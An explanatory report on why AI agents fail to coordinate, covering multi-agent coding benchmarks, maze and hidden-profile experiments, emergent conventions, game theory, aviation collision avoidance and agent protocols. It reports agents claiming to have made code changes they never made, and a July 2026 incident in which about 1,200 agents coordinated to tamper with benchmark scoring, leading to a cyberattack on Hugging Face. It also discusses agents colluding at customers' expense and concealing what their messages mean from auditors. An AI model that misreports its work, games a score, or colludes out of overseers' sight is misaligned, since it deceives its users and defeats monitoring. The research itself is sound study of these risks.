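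On average, success rates were 30% lower for pairs than for single agents. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing all the work. In a further test on 46 tasks where pairs did unusually well, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed 69% of the time with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual results with three and four agents were worse, so the agents seem to have interfered with one another.

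Neither the difficulty of dividing a program nor an agent's inability to build its feature can account for most of the pairs' poor performance. A later version of *CooperBench* tested both explanations. Pairs of human programmers completed nine out of ten tasks under the same conditions in which agents completed three out of ten. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone, pairs running on the best models still failed about half the time.

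### Agreeing where to work but not what to build

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. With most of the models, messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in different ways. But it didn't significantly change how often both features worked.

Agents mostly avoided conflicts by settling early who would edit what. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But two agents can edit different lines and still write incompatible code. In one case, a pair agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values that the two features had to share. They had the same problem as the agents that used metres and feet, even though they were exchanging messages.

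The researchers read through 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation: an agent doesn't take account of what its partner said it was doing | 42% | One agent explains where it will add some code, and the other carries on as though that code won't exist |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent reports that it has added a check, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
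| Communication: the agents don't exchange what they need to know | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

The two most common causes differ by only five cases in a sample of just 50 runs, so their order is uncertain. In the largest group of failures, the right message arrived but had no effect, so a better channel would not have been enough.

The agents gained nothing by breaking their commitments, unlike players who break promises in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that reports a change it has not made would also mislead a human user, so some of these failures may be ordinary unreliability. Such unreliability does more damage when a partner builds on the false report. The partner could not check the report because the agents worked on separate copies.

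*CooperBench* suggests that training may make coordination failures worse. Developers train models to look for evidence before accepting a claim, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy of the code must either trust its partner's word or ignore it. Successful pairs got around this problem by being specific. They confirmed a division of work with each other, set boundaries by line number, or offered a choice between two complete plans.

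*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a pair of agents that failed to coordinate. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain section of code, including the first agent's part of it, would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did so. This might have worked if the first agent had left the section out of its own copy. Either agent could have left the section to the other, but they had to agree on which one would. Hao Zhu, the first author of *CooperBench*, was surprised to find that fluent messages often hid such failures instead of resolving them.

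### Newer scores on the same tasks

Diyi Yang, the senior author of *CooperBench*, told Stanford HAI that social intelligence, not coding skill, was the main obstacle, and the researchers expected agents to need training to overcome it. They had found that better prompts made little difference. Later results suggest that the software around the agents can do a good deal without new training. *Relic* (2026) tested a system that organises two agents as equals, each with its own feature and with no permanent leader. On 47 tasks, all using Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

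| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| One agent builds both features | 26 of 47 |
| Two agents with the benchmark's standard set-up | 13 of 47 |
| Two agents organised by *Relic* | 28 of 47 |

The standard pair again did half as well as a single agent, although Opus 4.6 is a newer model than those in the original study. With *Relic*, the pair did at least as well as the single agent, though the two-task difference between them could easily be chance. On 469 tasks, *Relic* completed 79.1%, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier system of equals and 74.4% for the best earlier system with a leader. So the low scores for ordinary pairs depend on how developers connect the agents as well as on what the models can do.

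*Relic* probably helps most when one organisation runs both agents, because the organisation can put them in the same system. A company whose agent deals with an unfamiliar party's agent may not have that option, and its agent would then have to rely on conversation alone.

### Half a maze each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents collaborate through conversation alone. They gave two agents maps of the same six-by-six maze. Each map hid a random half of the squares, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, and the researchers didn't tell them how to describe positions or directions.

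The score measures how far along the route the agents got. If the shortest route is eight steps and they finish two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. For comparison, a single agent solved the maze from one complete map, and from both incomplete maps together. The second test shows whether the model can combine the two maps without a partner.

Almost all of the 32 models scored lower when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones. The models included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

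Two agents running on Grok 3 had this problem when one described squares by row and then column, while the other assumed column and then row. The second agent therefore took the first's (1, 2) to be (2, 1). The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same either way, so the agents had no early sign that anything was wrong. Each then found that its partner's map contradicted its own.

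### Different models, and who speaks first

The researchers also paired different models. These are the scores for three OpenAI models, with the agent that spoke first on the left:

| | Partner: o3 | Partner: GPT-4.1 | Partner: GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **o3 starts** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| **GPT-4.1 starts** | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini starts** | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

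Weak models did better with a strong partner, but the mixed pairs did worse than two copies of o3, even though o3 could have refused any bad move. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The order made no difference for o3 and GPT-4.1.

When o3 started, it listed the squares it could see, stated that the numbering began at the top left, and asked about the squares it was missing. When GPT-4.1-mini started, it suggested moving right, and o3 partly copied this style, planning one step at a time without establishing a complete map. Both agents kept to the convention the first message set, even when it was a poor one.

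To test this, Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message and then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. That message substantially improved the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half of the maze at that point, so it couldn't have given away the route. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the weaker agents had already been talking.

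Some pairs of models from different companies did worse than either model did with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with itself and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39, but together they scored 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which started. The drop to 0.32 is within the margin of error. Across a larger sample of conversations, copies of one model disagreed less often than different models did. Similarity may help in a maze because two copies are more likely to number the squares the same way, though the Grok agents show that it is no guarantee.

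More disagreement isn't necessarily bad. Grok 3 mini did nearly as well with several other companies' models as with a copy of itself, and it stood out for challenging mistakes. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly reported that a square was a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini's own map had shown a path there, and Gemini corrected itself.

### Facts that only one agent has

The agents in the maze knew that each had half the map, but in many groups, members don't know which of their facts the others lack. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job applicants. All four know the same two good things about the first applicant, and each also knows a different good thing about the second. Each agent knows more good things about the first applicant, but together they know four good things about the second and only two about the first. If the agents begin by stating which applicant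 they prefer, they will all name the first and may see no reason to say more.

Anthropic used this kind of problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile, to test groups of four agents running on the same model. The agents in each group discussed the problem, and then each voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but groups running on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. Groups of people make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

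These agents had no conflicting interests, so all of them would have preferred the outcome they missed. They had no way to recognise that a fact was worth sharing, or to take it seriously once most of the group had decided. More capable models performed better, which supports the view that greater ability reduces failures between agents with identical goals. However, Mythos 5 still performed worse than a single informed agent.

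Telling agents to trust one another more could help them use facts that only one of them knows, but it could also make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle notice contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

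### Swarms that build a game

Dozens of agents working on the same project can end up avoiding interference with one another instead of working together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository.

The researchers measured two things. One was how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared code. The other was how much the typical agent worked on files that others had also written. The five models fell into three patterns:

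| Models | Proposed changes that were merged | Work on shared files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | few, in large swarms | some |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | most | very little |
| Sonnet 5 | most | relatively high |

In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. The changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by having each agent keep to its own files, so the share of changes merged, taken alone, overstates how well these two models learned to coordinate relative to Sonnet 5.

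Keeping to one's own files can be reasonable. The successful pairs in *CooperBench* did something similar when they divided up lines of code. But a game's parts also need to fit together, and separate files don't ensure that. All the games were bad, including Sonnet 5's. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, and players couldn't understand the controls. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to a better product.

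The researchers also tried assigning roles to teams and making one agent a chief executive who gave the others orders. Neither had much effect, whereas having a lead produced large gains in the shared-budget scenarios. One difference is that the lead in those scenarios had a single limited resource to divide and a clear rule for dividing it, while a chief executive of 80 agents building a game has to decide what the game should be.

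### Why finding bugs was easier

Anthropic had more success with a swarm that looked for security flaws. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to search 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

The swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents running on the same model, each assigned to a different part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were in code that the independent agents hadn't been told to search. When Anthropic counted only the areas that both had searched, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. They mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common.

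This task is easier to coordinate because the agents barely depend on one another. If one misses a flaw, the others' findings are still valid, whereas one wrong assumption about units can ruin a whole program. The main risk is that several agents search the same place, which wastes effort but breaks nothing. An unread message also does less harm here than in a group dinner order.

Communication may still have been useful. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this approach to work better than uncoordinated searching in future. But unlike the independent agents, the swarm could also choose where to look. Testing 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would show how much of the difference came from communication.

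## Where shared rules come from

Many of the agents in these experiments could do the work but had no way to know which of several workable arrangements to follow. Shared rules can specify which one to use. Some rules develop through repeated encounters, and others depend on a signal that the agents receive. Engineers can also design rules in advance, either for one kind of situation or as general protocols for exchanging messages.

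### Conventions that nobody designs

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). He defined a convention as a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. All this must be common knowledge, and some other pattern must have been able to do the same job. By this standard, driving on the right is a convention but eating and sleeping are not. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

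A convention can arise without an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who row in time without making any promise. Repeated play can solve the dirt-road problem in the same way. After a run of meetings in which everyone kept right, a driver has reason to expect the next driver to keep right too.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models develop conventions like this. In a typical run, 24 agents based on one model met in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five meetings, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, the whole population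 was using the same letter by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer.

The agents reached agreement by keeping a letter after a match and switching after a failure. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its partner in the first meeting used the same letter again 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. A letter that gets slightly ahead by chance therefore produces more matches, and more agents come to use it.

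*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such agents always negotiate. In a similar game with 12 small models, ten usually formed a convention. In five of them, the first twenty meetings were all matches because every agent chose the first name on the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agreement took 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. The agents still settled on the same name as before, so they seem to have shared a preference for it from the start.

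This objection applies less to Ashery and colleagues' results, because they shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting and two of their four models showed no initial preference among the ten letters. But a shared preference can produce some of the agreement that we might attribute to repeated play.

Repeated play removes an agent's uncertainty about which convention its partner follows, but only if the agents meet often, recognise the situation as the same one, remember what happened and can tolerate some early failures. Two robotaxis from different companies might learn to pass each other after blocking a hundred streets, but learning this way would be unacceptable if the failures were collisions.

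### Why two populations may settle differently

In small populations, chance strongly influences which convention wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated much larger populations by recording how likely each model was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. As populations grew, the same word won more often, in one case rising from 63% to 100% of runs.

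The word a population of agents settles on can depend on the underlying model. In populations of 24 choosing between "her" and "his", agents based on Qwen and Phi tended to settle on "her", and those based on GPT-4o and Llama on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences before interacting. If a population that settled on "her" later had to work with one that settled on "his", their conventions would clash like those of agents from separate self-play runs.

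The difference comes from how models react to a mixed history. Ashery and colleagues had Llama 3.1 agents choose between M and Q. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing individual agents with no history would not reveal this bias towards M.

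*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether a word that always wins in large populations is a norm, since repeated runs no longer produce different results. The distinction between a norm and a shared bias matters little for coordination within one population, because either one prevents mismatches equally well. It matters more when different models interact, because their biases may differ.

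Even agents running on the same model can settle on different words depending on which agents can meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded behaviour in populations of up to 100,000 agents. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" prevailed over "he" in at least 95% of runs. When each agent could meet only four others, "he" prevailed in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with 100,000. Such reversals were rare. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word prevailed in most runs on every network.

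A population can also divide into groups with different conventions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) linked 16 agents so that each met only three others. In tightly clustered networks, pairs ended up matching about 90% of the time while several letters remained in use overall. The agents that connected clusters did worst. A developer who looked only at the average success rate could easily miss the split, which would become serious if agents from different clusters had to work together.

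### How a committed minority can change a convention

Once everyone follows a convention, an ordinary agent has no reason to leave it. A small group that always uses an alternative can still overturn the convention, because ordinary agents fail to coordinate whenever they meet a member of the group, and each failure gives them some reason to switch.

Suppose ordinary agents start with an old name, then use whichever of the old and new names they saw most often in their last five meetings. If 25% of a large population is committed to the new name, about 10% of the ordinary agents will see it in at least three of their five meetings and switch, raising its share to 33%. At that share, 20% of the ordinary agents will use it, which raises its share to 40%, and the change continues until everyone has switched. If only 10% of the population is committed, fewer than 1% of ordinary agents switch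 at first, and the new name's share never gets much above 11%. In this simple model, the tipping point is a committed share of about 16.5%.

In experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already established. A name the model tended to favour took a larger minority to overturn.

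Passaro and colleagues found that the minority's position in the network also matters. When a few agents had many contacts, the median tipping point was 3% if the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% if they were chosen at random, and 35% if they were the worst-connected. A popular booking service whose agent deals with everyone else's might set a convention for a whole market. That would be useful if the existing convention were poor, but an attacker could do the same thing without breaking into any other agent.

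### A referee's private advice

A shared signal can coordinate agents the first time they meet. In Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, the example is a game called chicken, in which each player can yield or dare:

| | Second player yields | Second player dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First player yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First player dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

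In two of the equilibria, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3. Yielding is then worth 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 4.67 and daring is worth 7 × 2/3 ≈ 4.67, so neither player gains by changing. But there is a one in nine chance that both dare and get nothing.

Now suppose a referee picks one of the other three cells at random, with equal probability, and privately tells each player only their own part. If both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, and they never both dare. Obeying is also each player's best reply to an obedient partner:

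- A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare. Yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.
- A player told to dare knows that the other was told to yield. Daring is worth 7, and yielding is worth 6.

Aumann calls this a correlated equilibrium because no player can gain by going against their advice while the others follow theirs. A public coin toss to decide who yields would also be a correlated equilibrium, but each player would average only 4.5. The players do better with the referee, who sometimes tells both to yield. This works only because the advice is private, since a player who knew that the other had also been told to yield would dare and get 7 instead of 6.

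The referee can raise the average payoff a little further, to 5.25, by telling both players to yield in half of the rounds. If it did so more often, a player told to yield would dare instead, because the other player would be likely enough to yield. A referee can't get players to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate would still defect.

A signal gives identical agents a way to act differently, and it can settle which outcome to pursue when agents favour different ones. For this to work, every agent must receive its signal, understand it in the same way and expect the others to obey. A traffic light meets these conditions because drivers already share the convention that red means stop.

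Aumann also proved that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a referee if they start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge that each does what is best given their own information. Agents from different developers may not start from the same probabilities, so a real signal is probably a safer basis for coordination than this theorem.

### Rules designed in advance

Designers can also set shared rules before the agents meet. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). They define a social law as a rule that forbids each agent some of its possible actions. The law is useful if every agent that obeys it can still reach its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

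Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrate this with robots that move around a grid. One law keeps every robot moving along the same one-way circuit through all the squares. The robots never collide and each eventually gets where it is going, but on a 10 by 10 grid a trip could take 99 moves instead of at most 18. A more complicated law allows much shorter trips when there are few robots. They also proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

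With a good law, agents don't have to predict one another or negotiate, but somebody has to foresee the situation, write the law and get every agent to obey it. The software that stopped agents from ordering dinner while messages were still unread enforced such a law. The coordination-friendly definition was a looser law that each model had to interpret for itself.

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which several manufacturers build to a common standard. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have one, the devices exchange messages so that they choose opposite directions. If both choose the same direction at once, the device on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The dining philosophers avoided deadlock similarly, using their numbers to decide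 who reached in which direction.

### When two sources of instruction compete

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance device instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their device, so both aircraft descended. They collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

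Either plan could have kept the Boeing and the Tupolev apart. The devices had chosen opposite directions for the two planes, and the controller meant the Boeing to stay level while the Tupolev went below it. The danger came from combining half of one plan with half of the other, a mismatch like the one in the program that used both metres and feet. The controller also didn't know what the devices had told the pilots.

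German investigators reported in 2004 that the regulations and manuals on using the devices were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since stated explicitly that pilots must follow the device's instructions when they conflict with a controller's.

AI agents could easily face the same problem. A robotaxi might have a rule for who goes first in a narrow street and also take instructions from a remote operator who can see only that car. An office agent may have to reconcile its user's instructions with those of a team lead. Adding another source of good advice can make such agents less safe unless they all rank the sources in the same order.

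### What agent protocols specify

Developers now have several protocols for connecting agents built by different companies. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, discuss three. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools. A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. The Open Floor Protocol, from a Linux Foundation group to which Zettl and Gosmar belong, lets several agents share a conversation:

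| | MCP | A2A | Open Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **How a participant describes itself** | list of tools | "agent card" listing skills | manifest listing abilities |
| **What they exchange** | requests and results | messages, tasks and results | envelopes containing what each agent said |
| **Turn-taking** | each request gets a reply | a task can pause for more input | agents request, receive and give up the floor |
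| **Which joint plan to follow** | left open | left open | left open |

These protocols help meet some of the assumptions behind cheap talk. They help agents send messages that the receiver can process, and Open Floor can prevent two agents from speaking at once. But two agents could exchange valid messages about a distance and still disagree about whether it is in metres or feet.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* lists what a full specification would have to settle: the agents, the messages they may send, who decides what, when the agents act, how their results are combined, when they stop and what happens if something fails. The three protocols leave most of this to developers. The designers of TCAS could settle it because they knew that the participants would be aircraft and that the choice would be up or down. Designers of a protocol for any agent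 doing any task can't assume nearly as much.

Some older protocols did include a procedure for deciding who does a task. In the contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the first agent awards it to one of them. This works provided that the agents already accept who is in charge of awarding the task. A2A gives agents similar roles when one works for another, but these roles are less help to two equals whose plans conflict.

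Zettl and Gosmar's experiment suggests that exchanging messages is the easy part of coordination. They divided programming tasks among three agents that planned, wrote and reviewed the code. Open Floor added only 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the running time. But when all three agents used Claude Opus 5.5, the team cost 3.2 times as much as one call to the same model and solved no more tasks. The researchers had assigned the roles in advance, so the agents never had to choose a plan together.

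Protocols also don't fully cover identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the gaps to fill. An agent's description of its own skills doesn't prove whom it works for or whether that person will honour its agreements.

### Whether the same tools help agents collude

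A tool that helps agents settle on the same equilibrium can also help them settle on one that harms everyone else. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment rigged bids using a rota called the "phases of the moon" to decide whose turn it was to submit the low bid. The rota kept their bids coordinated at their customers' expense. AI agents acting for sellers could use a shared signal to take turns in the same way.

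Agents with a good communication channel can also organise against the people who run them. Passaro and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents coordinated projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

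This objection is strongest against general-purpose channels. TCAS messages are about avoiding a collision, so they would be of little use to a cartel. But agents can use a protocol that carries any text to share prices or plans to cheat. A common format helps auditors only if they can see the messages and the agents don't hide what the messages mean.

Withholding such tools would do little to prevent collusion, however. Sellers that meet repeatedly may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and agents can follow a rota using only a calendar. Without the tools, honest agents would also keep blocking streets and overwriting each other's code. It seems better to use narrow rules where the situation is predictable, and to monitor open channels most closely where outsiders stand to lose, as in bidding and pricing.

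### Agreeing on a standard

A protocol works only if enough developers adopt it, and adopting one is itself a coordination game. Suppose ten developers use an old protocol, and each gains 1 from every other developer whose agents can work with its own. A new protocol would raise this gain to 2. Each developer gets 9 now and would get 18 if all ten switched, but a developer that switches alone gets nothing.

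A developer gains by switching once at least four others have. With four on the new protocol, it gets 8 if it switches and 5, from the remaining users of the old protocol, if it stays. A coalition of five could therefore start the change. Each member would get 8 at first, down from 9, until the other five found it worthwhile to join.

Switching protocols is easier than changing which side of the road people drive on, because an agent can support both the old protocol and the new one. If supporting both lowers a developer's payoff by 3, a developer that goes first loses 3 instead of 9 when nobody follows. It still needs four others to do the same before it gains. Supporting both doesn't help when the protocols give conflicting instructions, as the controller and the devices did at Überlingen.

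Developers may also disagree about which standard is best, since each would have a head start if its own were adopted. Their problem then looks more like the battle of the sexes than a stag hunt, and their negotiations can fail for the same reasons as negotiations between agents.

An authority can impose a shared rule. The United States Congress, for example, required airlines to install TCAS after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how far a common authority governs the agents. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can choose a rule for them. When several organisations share a platform, they can make common rules a condition of taking part. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and single organisations and voluntary coalitions cannot close some of the gaps.

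Philosophers have worried about a similar regress in the origin of language. Bertrand Russell pointed out that people who couldn't yet speak could hardly have met to agree on what to call a cow. Lewis answered that a convention doesn't need prior agreement, because people can come to expect a pattern by seeing one another follow it. Developers can likewise copy the protocol most of their partners already use. That may end the regress, but it gives a large advantage to whichever protocol gets ahead first, which may not be the best one.
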